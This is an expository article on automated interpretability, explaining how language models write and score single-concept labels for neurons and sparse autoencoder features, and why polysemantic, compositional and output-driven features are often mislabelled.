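# Single-concept labels for neural network features that respond to several things

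## How language models label the features of other models

A feature label is a short phrase, such as "legal terms and court case references", that describes what one unit inside a neural network responds to. Large language models contain far too many units for people to examine one by one, so since 2023 researchers have had other language models write and grade the labels, a practice called automated interpretability. Most labels name a single concept. But some units respond to several unrelated things, or to one thing only in a particular setting, and a single-concept label misdescribes them even when it gets a good grade.

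### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers transform one after another. Each layer contains a feed-forward block that computes a set of intermediate values, and each of these values is the activation of one neuron. In their survey of labelling methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as firing on a token whenever its activation there is positive.

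Many neurons respond to more than one concept, which makes them harder to label. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A model can represent more concepts than that, each with its own direction, if the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference when two concepts occur together, so the arrangement is useful only if each concept is rare. As a result, each concept is spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

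Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the assumption that each activation vector *x* is a sum of a few concept directions out of a large unknown stock. They train a small second network to recover that stock. Its first step computes a list of coefficients, *c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and the list is longer than *x* itself. Its second step rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, *x̂* = Σ *cₖfₖ*. Training minimises

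‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Each position in *c* is one sparse autoencoder unit, and "feature" refers to these units as well as neurons.

If activations are sums of a few concept directions, a unit that blended two unrelated concepts would worsen the reconstruction whenever only one of them was present, so training should separate them. Cunningham and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which a sparsity penalty recovers the true directions. They also found a unit in a small model that activates almost only on apostrophes, while the nearest single dimension of the model's own activations mixed apostrophes with other things. But the loss favors only accurate reconstruction with few active units, so researchers have to check whether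 each unit stands for one concept that people can name. Even the apostrophe unit does not activate on some apostrophes, which other units pick up in particular contractions.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Anthropic's researchers soon trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production-scale model (Templeton, 2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the method's known faults: units that never activate, duplicate units, units that split or absorb one another's concepts, and dictionaries that differ from one training run to the next. Nobody can read 34 million features by hand, so researchers use language models to label them.

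### From activations to a label

The procedure has three steps. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most fully documented version, and its settings indicate the quantities involved.

First they run the model over 10 million tokens of web text, cut into stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active. Fewer than 60 of an autoencoder's many thousands of units are active on any one token, so rare features provide few examples to base a label on. In an autoencoder with 131,000 units, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9b, about 30% of the units in each layer were active no more than 200 times in the whole sample, and 15% were never active.

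The researcher next selects example passages, either those on which the feature is most strongly active or a sample from its whole range of strength, and this choice changes the label. Paulo and colleagues give a model called the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath. The explainer writes a short description of the pattern. One example in its instructions marks the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" as active, and gives the sample answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

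The explainer receives only these excerpts, not the network, the training data or (in this version, at least) the text on which the feature did not activate. Its label is therefore a guess about a large population of passages, based on a small sample.

In the last step, another model, the judge, receives the label without the examples and predicts where the feature is active. The label's score measures how accurate these predictions are.

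### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The judge can make its predictions in several ways, and the scores that result are not interchangeable.

A simulation score is the correlation between a feature's true activations and a judge's guesses of them at every token. In the sample for the idiom label, the words "we'll be laughing till the cows come home" have true activations of 0 on the first three words, 5 on "till" and "the", and 8 on "cows", "come" and "home". A judge that guesses 0 for the first three words and 7 for the rest scores 0.94 over those eight words. Guessing 1 instead of 7 would give the same score, since correlation ignores scale. A real test pools the tokens of several passages.

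In detection, the judge reads a whole passage instead of individual tokens and answers yes or no to whether the feature is active anywhere in it. The instructions of Paulo and colleagues include an example with five passages and the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The correct answer is yes for a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and for one that mentions a tackle and a guard, and no for the other three, including one about a defensive end. It is hard to see how anyone could tell from the label that the tackle and guard passage is a yes and the defensive end passage is a no, and this is a fair example of how loosely a short phrase can fit a feature.

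Fuzzing again tests individual tokens, but the answer is still yes or no. The judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the right ones are marked. With the same football label, marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "about" and "men" in a sentence on offensive line coaches is not.

Paulo and colleagues score detection on 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strength, and 100 that do not. Because the two groups are the same size, accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages the judge accepts and the share of other passages it rejects. A judge that accepts 80 of the activating passages and rejects 90 of the others scores (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85. Guessing scores about 0.5. In their tests, randomly chosen labels had a median score of 0.51, and the explainer's labels had a median of 0.74.

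Across 800 labels, the rank correlation between fuzzing and simulation was 0.75, but between detection and simulation it was only 0.44, because detection tests whether a label fits the kind of passage, while the other two test whether it fits the exact token. Fuzzing tracked people's ratings of 81 labels best (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). All three measures share weaknesses, such as their dependence on which passages go into the test.

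All three scores also work poorly for some features because the text that activates them has no simple description. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature in Gemma 2 9b that makes the model produce words related to reputation. For such features, they propose labels that describe the feature's effect on the model's output, and a score that tests the label by intervening on the feature.

### From GPT-2's neurons to millions of labels

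*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 9 May 2023), by a team at OpenAI, introduced both the explainer and the simulation score and first applied the procedure to neurons. GPT-4 wrote the labels and simulated the activations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. The team tested each label on ten passages, five that contained top activations and five drawn at random.

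OpenAI's summary, which has the same title, covers all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) put the number above 0.8 at about 1,700 in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Both numbers are well under 1% of the total. OpenAI found most of the neurons with good scores not very interesting. Larger explainer models did better, but GPT-4 still did worse than people.

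A low score could mean either that GPT-4 had missed the pattern or that the neuron had no pattern a short phrase could describe. OpenAI raised the second possibility at the time, noting that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for. The paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao as the first on the team to notice that the labels were overly broad.

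Sparse autoencoders promised better subjects, and Cunningham and colleagues tested them with the same score. Their units beat neurons and several standard decompositions by a wide margin in the early layers of a small model, and by very little in the final one. The labels of the first five units in one layer give an idea of what a typical result looked like:

| Label that GPT-4 wrote | Simulation score |
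|---|---|
| parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w' | 0.55 |
| the number '5', with weaker activation for personal names and some nouns (shortened) | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The label with the highest score is the only one that mentions unrelated triggers. Five units are too few to support a claim about labels in general, but they do show that an explainer can name more than one thing. Much of the early evidence that autoencoder units are cleaner than neurons came from automated scores of this kind, so that argument is partly circular and only as reliable as the scores.

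In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published a cheaper pipeline built on detection and fuzzing. It estimated that labeling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Meta's open Llama 3.1 model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues developed the pipeline into a software library called Delphi. They argued that yes-or-no tests were justified because an autoencoder unit is inactive on nearly every token, so knowing whether it is active captures most of what there is to predict.

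By their later figures, writing labels for a million features costs about $200. Testing the labels by detection, with 100 passages per feature and Llama 3.1 70b as judge, costs $588 per 100,000 features, close to thirty times as much per feature as writing them. For the same 100,000 features, fuzzing costs $676 and simulation costs between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on the technique. A laboratory that wants scores for millions of labels therefore has a strong reason to prefer detection or fuzzing to simulation.

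The group and Neuronpedia, a public reference site for browsing features, released labels for several sets of autoencoders on Gemma 2 9b, with 16,000 or 131,000 units each, and on Llama 3.1 8b, with 262,000. Many people now first encounter a feature through such a label, usually without seeing the forty passages it was based on.

### What a reader takes a label to mean

A reader who sees a feature labeled "days of the week" will normally assume that it is active wherever a day of the week appears, is active nowhere else, and represents only days of the week.

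Huang and colleagues give the first two assumptions an exact form. They treat a label *E* as a set of strings, those that fit the description. The label is right about a feature *a*, over a collection of test inputs, if for every input *q*

*a*(*q*) > 0 if and only if *q* belongs to *E*.

A single-concept label can include inputs that don't activate a feature and leave out inputs that do. Both happened with one of the GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 labelled "days of the week". The neuron was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

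Coverage is the share of a feature's activations that occur on text matching the label. It tests the assumption that the feature is active only where the concept is present, and the Philadelphia sentence lowers it. Precision is the share of text matching the label that activates the feature. It tests the assumption that the feature is active wherever the concept is present, and the silent "Thursday" lowers it. Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons from those scoring 0.8 or more and found an average precision of 0.64 and an average coverage of 0.50, so even for the best-scoring labels, half of the activations on average fell outside the description.

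An example from EleutherAI shows how a label's coverage and precision can differ. Suppose that a feature is active on the word "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains "stop" 1,000 times, 30 of them after "don't" and 20 after "won't". The label "the word stop" has a coverage of 50/50, or 1, and a precision of 50/1,000, or 0.05. The label "stop after don't" has a precision of 30/30, or 1, and a coverage of 30/50, or 0.6.

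Coverage and precision do not measure whether a label describes a single concept. A set of strings can be any assortment, so the label "Korean text or HTTP requests" could reach perfect coverage and precision on a feature that responds to exactly those two. Readers infer that the concept is one thing because the label is a single noun phrase, but the standard tests do not check this. Ordinary language can also make labels ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003.

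The vocabulary is a trap here, because the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" depend on what a paper regards as the classifier. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a classifier that predicts whether the feature is active. Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet runs the other way, with the feature as a detector of the concept. As *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of that work, puts the definition, "specificity" there is the probability that the concept is relevant given that the feature activates. The same word then refers to different shares of the text:

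| Share of the text | Name if the label is the classifier | Name if the feature is the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage**: where the feature is active, how much matches the label | sensitivity, recall (as in Paulo and colleagues) | precision; "specificity" in Anthropic's usage |
| **Precision**: where the text matches the label, on how much the feature is active | precision | sensitivity, recall |
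| Where the feature is inactive, how much does not match the label | specificity (as in Paulo and colleagues) | negative predictive value |
| Where the text does not match the label, on how much the feature is inactive | negative predictive value | specificity in the textbook sense |

As Anthropic uses the term, the label "the word stop" has a specificity of 1.0, the best possible, although it is the broader of the two labels for the "stop" feature and is wrong about 950 of the 1,000 occurrences. Feldhus and Kopf describe the same measure alongside "purity", their word for precision, which is high when a label covers only what the feature responds to. By the definition above, specificity in Anthropic's sense should be grouped with coverage instead.

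## When a feature stands for one concept, several, or a combination

A single-concept label is accurate when the feature is active on exactly the text that fits the label. A label can fail this test in several ways, and each misleads readers differently.

| Case | The feature is active on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow concept | all of A, a small and uniform set | the phrase "make sure" |
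| One broad concept | all of A, a large and varied set | passages about food |
| Unrelated triggers | A or B | Socrates and Los Angeles |
| Conjunction | A, but only in context B | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
| Concept with exceptions | A, apart from a few members | words that start with S, but not "short" |

A feature with unrelated triggers is polysemantic, and a feature that needs several conditions at once is compositional. Some features fit more than one category, depending on how finely one divides concepts, but each category needs a different check.

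### Checking each case on an example

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The autoencoder with 1,536 units has a unit for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 units has no similar unit. A label for such a feature is easy to check, because a passage either contains the phrase or doesn't.

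It is harder to confirm that a feature stands for one broad concept. Paulo and colleagues show a feature in Gemma 2 9b that is active on text about leftovers, about eating, serving and storing food, and about the pleasure people take in it. The word "food" covers all of this, and their label about food scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. Those scores mostly show that the activating passages are about food. The other passages in the test came from random text, so the test was unlikely to include a passage about food on which the feature is inactive.

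Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature with two unrelated triggers, mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A label that names only Socrates is wrong about every mention of the city. Whether a test catches this error depends on its passages. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither trigger, and in that case a judge that always answers "inactive" gets a perfect score whatever the label is. Detection, as Paulo and colleagues run it, avoids this particular problem by including passages that activate the feature.

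One feature in Gemma 2 9b is active on "buffer", "buff" and Buffy, the television character. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only top-activating examples, it wrote a label about buffers as things that separate or protect. That label scored 0.74 on detection. When they sampled examples from the feature's whole range of activation, the explainer added the colloquial words and Buffy to the label, and the score rose to 0.93.

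One can check for a conjunction by keeping the word and changing its surroundings. If a feature is active on "stop" in "don't stop" but not in "the next stop", the label "the word stop" is too broad. If it is also active in "won't stop", it could be described as a mixture of two phrases, "don't stop" and "won't stop", or as a single conjunction of "stop" with negation. Negation is the better description if the feature is also active on "can't stop" and "didn't stop", and the two phrases are better if it is not. Test sentences must be chosen carefully because, as EleutherAI warns, a language model asked to write them from a label might use only "don't" and never try "won't".

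In an example from *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a feature is active on words that start with S except "short", which activates a feature specific to that word instead. Researchers call this feature absorption, and *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the resulting gaps as "blind spots". An exception is a kind of conjunction, because "A except E" means "A and not E", but leaving an exception out of a label can cause a much smaller error. With the invented counts from earlier, the label "the word stop" is wrong for about 95% of the text it matches. If "short" made up 1% of the S-words in a corpus, the label "words that start with S" would be wrong for about 1% of the text it matches, and the error would barely affect most scores. Someone who used the feature to find S-words would still miss "short" every time.

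An explainer is unlikely to discover an exception by itself, because the passages it receives don't show which words are missing. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption as a mismatch between label and feature, in which a detector intended for a general concept fails to activate on a sizable part of a more specific one. The feature behaves as training shaped it, and the error comes from labeling it with the general concept.

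### Why training favors combinations and exceptions

The sparsity penalty in the training loss, α‖*c*‖₁, can favor a combination over its parts, as a short calculation shows.

Leask and colleagues point out that if a model represents three colors and three shapes, a small autoencoder could use six units, one for each color and one for each shape, while a larger one could use nine, one for each pairing, such as "blue square". Suppose that the directions for blue and square, *f*₁ and *f*₂, have length one and are at right angles, and that a blue square appears in the activations as *f*₁ + *f*₂. With separate units, both coefficients are 1 and the penalty is 2α. A single "blue square" unit has the direction (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2, so a coefficient of √2 gives the same vector with a penalty of 1.41α, about 30% lower. Training therefore favors the nine combined units when there is room for them, even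 if color and shape vary independently in the text.

The same arithmetic produces exceptions, where a unit for a general feature stays inactive on a specific case. "Short" starts with S, so separate units for "short" and for words starting with S would both be active whenever it appears. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models this formally with two autoencoders. On "short", one uses both units, and the other uses a single unit whose direction already includes the general feature's contribution. The sum is the same, so the second autoencoder's general unit can stay at zero, which lowers the penalty.

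Splitting a broad feature into narrower ones is different because, in the simplest case, it doesn't change the loss. In the same formal model, a parent unit has direction *d* and activation *z*. Several child units share the direction *d* and divide the parent's inputs between them, each taking the value *z* on its own part and 0 elsewhere. Exactly one child is active on any input, so the children's contributions add up to *zd* and their total activation is *z*, the same as the parent's. Neither term of the loss changes. Real children usually have slightly different directions and so reconstruct a little better. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, split into three in a larger autoencoder, one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for encoded ordinary text.

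### Whether "A or B" can be one concept

Almost any two things fall under some umbrella term, which makes it hard to define a polysemantic feature. The Socrates and Los Angeles feature could be labeled "proper names", and buffers and Buffy could be grouped as words that begin with "buff".

There is a serious argument that a feature is polysemantic only relative to a chosen level of detail. A feature is polysemantic if it covers more than one concept, and the number it covers depends on the set of concepts used for counting, even though the network stays the same. If the set contains individual people and individual cities, the Socrates and Los Angeles feature covers two. If it contains every possible collection of texts, including the texts that mention either Socrates or Los Angeles, the same feature covers one, and so does every other possible feature. If it contains only single words,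 a feature for "days of the week" covers seven.

There is also no agreed list of concepts to rely on. Dictionary writers have long worked on a version of this problem, and they still count word senses very differently. WordNet, a database of English word senses, lists 57 senses of "run" and 45 of "set", while *OpenGloss* (2025), a synthetic dictionary meant partly for students, lists 6 and 10. For "algorithm", however, WordNet lists one sense and OpenGloss lists two. OpenGloss attributes such gaps to different aims in dictionary writing, not to errors in either resource.

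The calculation about splitting gives reason to doubt that the network has its own concepts at a definite level of detail, which would settle the matter. The loss is the same for one broad unit as for several narrow ones with the same direction, and which of them an autoencoder learns depends on the number of units the researcher gave it. Zhang and Wang explain that an autoencoder with fewer units than there are concepts has to omit some concepts or make some units cover several, while one with more units than concepts ends up with unused or duplicate units. But this assumes that the layer has an ideal number of concepts, and nobody knows that number. Leask and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the choice of dictionary size is subjective.

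I find most of this argument convincing as a point about the word "polysemantic", but it does much less to excuse a bad label, because labels have testable consequences. "Proper names" implies that the feature is active on "Aristotle" and "Chicago". If it isn't, the label is wrong, even if proper names are a natural category. Trying new cases then distinguishes a broad concept from an umbrella term for two unrelated triggers, because only the broad concept lets a reader predict those cases correctly.

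*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives an example of such a test. A feature in an autoencoder with about 4,000 units is active on the word "transform", the Transformers toy and film franchise, electrical transformers, mathematical transforms and the idea of change. "Words that contain 'transform'" fails as a single label, because the feature also activates on a question without those letters, about whether Autobots, the heroes of the franchise, are stronger than their enemies. In a larger autoencoder with 131,000 units, the same question activates the franchise feature but none of the smaller feature's other counterparts, so at that level of detail the smaller autoencoder's feature is a mixture.

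The buffer feature might instead stand for a single concept, one about spelling. If it were active on every word that begins with "buff" and on nothing else, "words that begin with 'buff'" would be an accurate label. The explainer's longer label also mentions zones and cushions, so testing the feature on a few passages containing those words would show whether the spelling label is enough.

A test of whether a feature stands for one concept needs a level of detail fixed beforehand. Otherwise the label "Socrates or Los Angeles" passes every test, and its defender can insist that it names one concept. Zhang and Wang define a feature as monosemantic only with respect to a set of concepts fixed "at a stated explanatory granularity". Researchers can check this condition directly in synthetic data, where they know all the concepts. In a real language model, they can only check whether a label predicts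 the feature's behavior on new text, and the result still depends on the level of detail, the test passages, the explainer and the judge.

Fixing a level does seem to make agreement possible. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports how often three lexicographers chose the same sense for a word in context, over 363 items. With WordNet's fine senses, all three agreed on 52.5% of the words that had two candidate senses, and on only 27% of those with eight or more. With a coarser list of senses, agreement stayed between 59% and 74% however many fine senses a word had. The pattern also holds in a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, which is more likely with coarser senses. Labeling features is a different task from judging word senses, so the parallel is suggestive at best, but it does indicate that people can judge coarse distinctions fairly reliably even when they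 disagree about fine ones.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) looks for a sign of unity that depends less on human categories. It measures a structural property called stability, which its theory ties to a necessary condition for having one meaning. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder, stability rises with measured monosemanticity (a rank correlation of 0.71). If that holds up, some levels of detail may suit a network better than others. But the comparison still relies on a measure of monosemanticity, and any such measure depends on a decision about what counts as one meaning.

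### Features that break into parts

Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features can be broken into smaller parts. They collected the directions of the 49,152 units in an autoencoder on GPT-2 Small, where a unit's direction is the vector it adds to the reconstruction. They then trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, to rebuild those directions from a smaller dictionary of 2,304 parts. On average, it used four parts for each direction.

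The best-known example is the feature for Albert Einstein, whose parts have labels such as science and scientists, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The feature for rugby breaks into sports activities, sports leagues, references to Ireland, words starting with R, and a general part for activities and actions. The feature for Android, the operating system, breaks into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

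To check that the parts made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's parts and asked which of five feature labels they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The task was fairly easy because the four wrong options were labels of random features. GPT-4o-mini had also written all the labels, and it based each part's label on the labels and examples of the features that use that part, about 85 on average by the numbers above. The correct feature label therefore had some influence on the part labels. The second autoencoder also accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave almost half of the differences between features' directions unexplained.

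A feature can have a single-concept label even if its direction has several parts. The Einstein feature isn't active on every mention of Germany or electricity. If it is active on every mention of Einstein and nothing else, "Albert Einstein" has perfect coverage and precision, and the parts describe what the feature contributes to the model's activations. Among the five cases, it is a narrow concept, or a conjunction if one thinks of Einstein as a famous German scientist whose name starts with E. The decomposition shows that a bigger dictionary doesn't keep producing simpler units, but "Albert Einstein" can still accurately describe where the feature is active.

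The comparison between dictionary sizes supports the same reading. When the researchers added units from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, as "make sure" did, because they carried information the smaller one had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated information the smaller one already had. Some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's units at once, as a "blue square" unit would resemble both "blue" and "square". The experiments cover GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B but no very large autoencoders. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a way to discourage such combinations by training two autoencoders together in a process that penalizes the first for each unit whose direction the second can easily rebuild.

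Some informal experiments have also tried to break features apart by testing them on inputs based on their labels. In one, ChatGPT divided the labels of randomly chosen Gemma 2 2B features into five sub-topics each and wrote three phrases for every sub-topic. About 35% of the features were active across all their sub-topics. Others were active on only part of what the label covered. A feature labeled as historical and political terms to do with Denmark was active mostly on war, especially the German occupation, which makes it closer to a conjunction of Denmark and war than to the broad concept in its label. Around a third were not active on any of the phrases, in some cases because the phrases described a pattern, such as curly braces, without containing it. The sample was small and the method rough, so the percentages are unreliable, but the Danish feature shows how a label can look right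 until someone tests the other topics it covers.

### Mixed triggers with a single effect

All of these checks use the text that activates a feature. An active feature also adds its direction to the model's activations and so changes which words the model is likely to produce next. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as two sets of weights, one that reads from the activations and one that writes to them, and note that either can be interpretable without the other.

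The reputation feature in Gemma 2 9b, mentioned in the previous section, is interpretable mainly by its effect on the model's output. Its label scores only 0.6 on detection, not far above guessing. The feature is active where the next word is likely to relate to reputation, and the text before such a word can be about almost anything. EleutherAI found a similar feature in a model called Pythia. It is active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, in which the explainer, Llama, at first found no pattern. Although these triggers are mixed, the feature has a single effect, which is to make words such as "her", "she" and "herself" more likely. Llama added this effect to its label when given a list of those words.

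Paulo and colleagues call these output features, and their intervention score tests a label for the effect. The researcher strengthens the feature while the model continues a prompt, and also lets the model continue the same prompt normally. A language model then reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the label as a description of what the text contains an unusual amount of. The score is the average increase in the log probability of the label:

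*S* = average of [log *p*(label | text with the intervention) − log *p*(label | normal text)]

If the label "reputation" has a probability of 0.0001 after the normal text and 0.002 after the altered text, that prompt contributes log 20, or about 3. A strong enough intervention makes the model repeat the same few words whatever the prompt, which would make any feature easy to label. The researchers therefore compare features only at a fixed intervention strength, measured by how much the intervention shifts the model's next-word probabilities.

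Features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than random directions, and their own labels scored higher than labels shuffled between features, so the score does measure something. Across features in layer 32, this score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score of their input labels, so the features that are hardest to describe by their triggers are, on average, somewhat easier to describe by their effects. This weakly supports the idea that some low fuzzing scores come from labeling a feature by its triggers when its effects would be easier to describe. The correlation mostly disappears in early layers, because few features there have effects that are easy to describe. It is also small in the last layer, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

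Some features need a label that covers both what activates them and how they affect the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about business and financial competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the triggers and the effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". "Business competition" would be a fair label for the triggers and "war" for the effect, but a reader who saw only one of these labels would misjudge what the feature does.

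Two proposed methods find a feature's effect on the model's output with little compute. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, and takes the words with the highest and lowest results. The second strengthens the feature on 32 random prompts and records which words' scores change most. An explainer then turns the list of words into a label. Labels based on activating passages were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, labels based on the word lists were usually better at predicting its effect on generated text, and combinations of the two generally did best on both.

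The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B:

| Relation between the input label and the output label | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They included only labels that had passed both tests, so the shares for all features could be quite different. Even among these features, on which the method worked, more than half had an output label that added something to the input label or was unrelated to it.

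How clear a feature's meaning is on each side also depends on its layer. Liu and Deng counted a feature as having a clear meaning on one side if the ten words most closely tied to it there were mostly variants of one word, or close to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, features with a clear meaning on the reading side were common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. On the writing side, almost no features qualified in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. The exact shares depend on cutoffs they chose by inspection, but the direction of the trend stayed much the same when they varied the cutoffs.

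A single effect can also be spread over several features. Zhang and Wang found two features in a small Pythia model, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the sample, one was active 316 times, the other 57 times, and both at once only 7 times. Their writing directions are similar, however, with a cosine of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the score of the word "aim" by about the same amount. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. They illustrate the general idea with a direction for color that an autoencoder divides among several features, each active only when color occurs in a particular grammatical or social context. Each of these features responds to a conjunction of color and context, and a label that describes only its triggers would give a reader no reason to suspect that the others exist.

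## Why the labelling model almost always gives an answer

An explainer that receives passages with nothing in common could answer that it finds no pattern. That answer is correct for some features, either because their triggers are unrelated or because no short phrase covers them. But published prompts give the explainer little opportunity to say this, and no study seems to have counted how often it does. The available evidence comes from the wording of those prompts and from tests on features that should be hard to label.

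### Abstaining, hedging and scoring badly

An explainer abstains when it finds no single pattern and so gives the feature no label. Anyone who looks up the feature can then see that it has none.

A label full of qualifications still counts as an answer. Paulo and colleagues print the labels of eight features, picked at random from those active on one ordinary sentence. One label begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts" and, after more qualifications, ends with "varied applications and contexts". A person can tell that the explainer had trouble describing the feature, but the judge treats the label like any other description.

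A low score comes later, from the judge, and doesn't show whether a better label exists.

The best label for the imaginary feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles is "Socrates or Los Angeles". "Greek philosophers" would be a confident label, but it should lose points on passages about the city. "Names of people and places, often historical" would be a hedged label, and "No single pattern" would be an abstention. If the prompt only added the option of saying "none", the model could choose it and leave a feature with two clear triggers unlabelled.

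### The instructions that explainers receive

Paulo and colleagues ask their explainer for a concise description of what the examples have in common and the patterns it found, and tell it that it need not mention uninformative examples. This is sensible for noisy data, but it also lets the explainer leave out passages that don't fit, which may be the only sign of a second trigger.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied how much scores change when researchers vary parts of the labeling procedure. Their prompt leaves more room for uncertainty. It tells the explainer to focus on the pattern common to all the examples and adds, "If the pattern is unclear, say so honestly". However, the message that delivers the examples asks for a description of one to two sentences "starting directly with the concept", so an explainer that found the pattern unclear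 would have to ignore part of the request to say so. One variant also limits the answer to ten words.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, introduce an autoencoder trained on data from whichever layer most affects each prediction. To compare its features with those of other autoencoders, they have GPT-4o classify each feature's "dominant trigger type" as a word or word family, a concept that different words express, a contextual pattern, or punctuation, fragments and noise. GPT-4o also scores each feature from 5, for a clear pattern without exceptions, down to 1, for "No discernible pattern". The reply format includes a one-sentence description whatever the score, so even a feature with no discernible pattern gets one.

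| Study | Explainer | What the prompt requests | Length | Nearest thing to declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison | what the examples have in common | "concise" | leaving out uninformative examples |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini | the pattern common to all examples | one or two sentences, or ten words | saying that the pattern is unclear |
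| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4o | the dominant type of trigger | one sentence | a score of 1 next to the description |

The models in the table date from 2024, assuming Gemini Flash is version 1.5, the one whose report van der Ben and colleagues cite. There seems to be no published test of whether labelling models released in 2026 decline to give a label more often, and the older results don't show what to expect. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little higher than Llama's, and that both were similar to labels written by a person. A stronger model might be better at detecting that the passages share nothing important, but it might also be better at finding a phrase that covers them all.

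The average scores in *ScopeSAE* put a rough upper limit on how often GPT-4o found no pattern. Zeng and colleagues rated 100 features per method, and in one setting their own features averaged 4.44 out of 5. Together those features fell 56 points short of a perfect score. A feature that scores 1 falls four points short, so at most 14 of the 100 can have scored 1. The same calculation gives a limit of 21 for a standard autoencoder, which averaged 4.15, though the true number could be zero in both cases.

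On a random sample of 100 features, human annotators using the same instructions gave 91 the same score as GPT-4o, so the model was not just being generous by the rubric's standard. But the rubric itself allows some mixture, since a feature with "one or two deviating examples" still earns a 4. Zeng and colleagues also sampled only features that passed a strength threshold in at least four contexts, which probably removed some of the least coherent ones.

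### How a mixed feature ends up with one label

Suppose a feature has two unrelated triggers, one strong and one weak. Van der Ben and colleagues normally show the labelling model the ten passages on which a feature is most active, so it may see no examples of the weak trigger. Sampling passages at random reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the weak trigger accounts for 10% of the feature's passages, ten random passages will miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Forty passages will miss it only 1.5% of the time, but they may include just a few examples, which the labelling model can treat as noise.

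The request is then worded as if a pattern exists. If a feature has two equally important triggers, a question about the "common pattern" or the "dominant" trigger has no natural answer, and the length limits discourage listing both.

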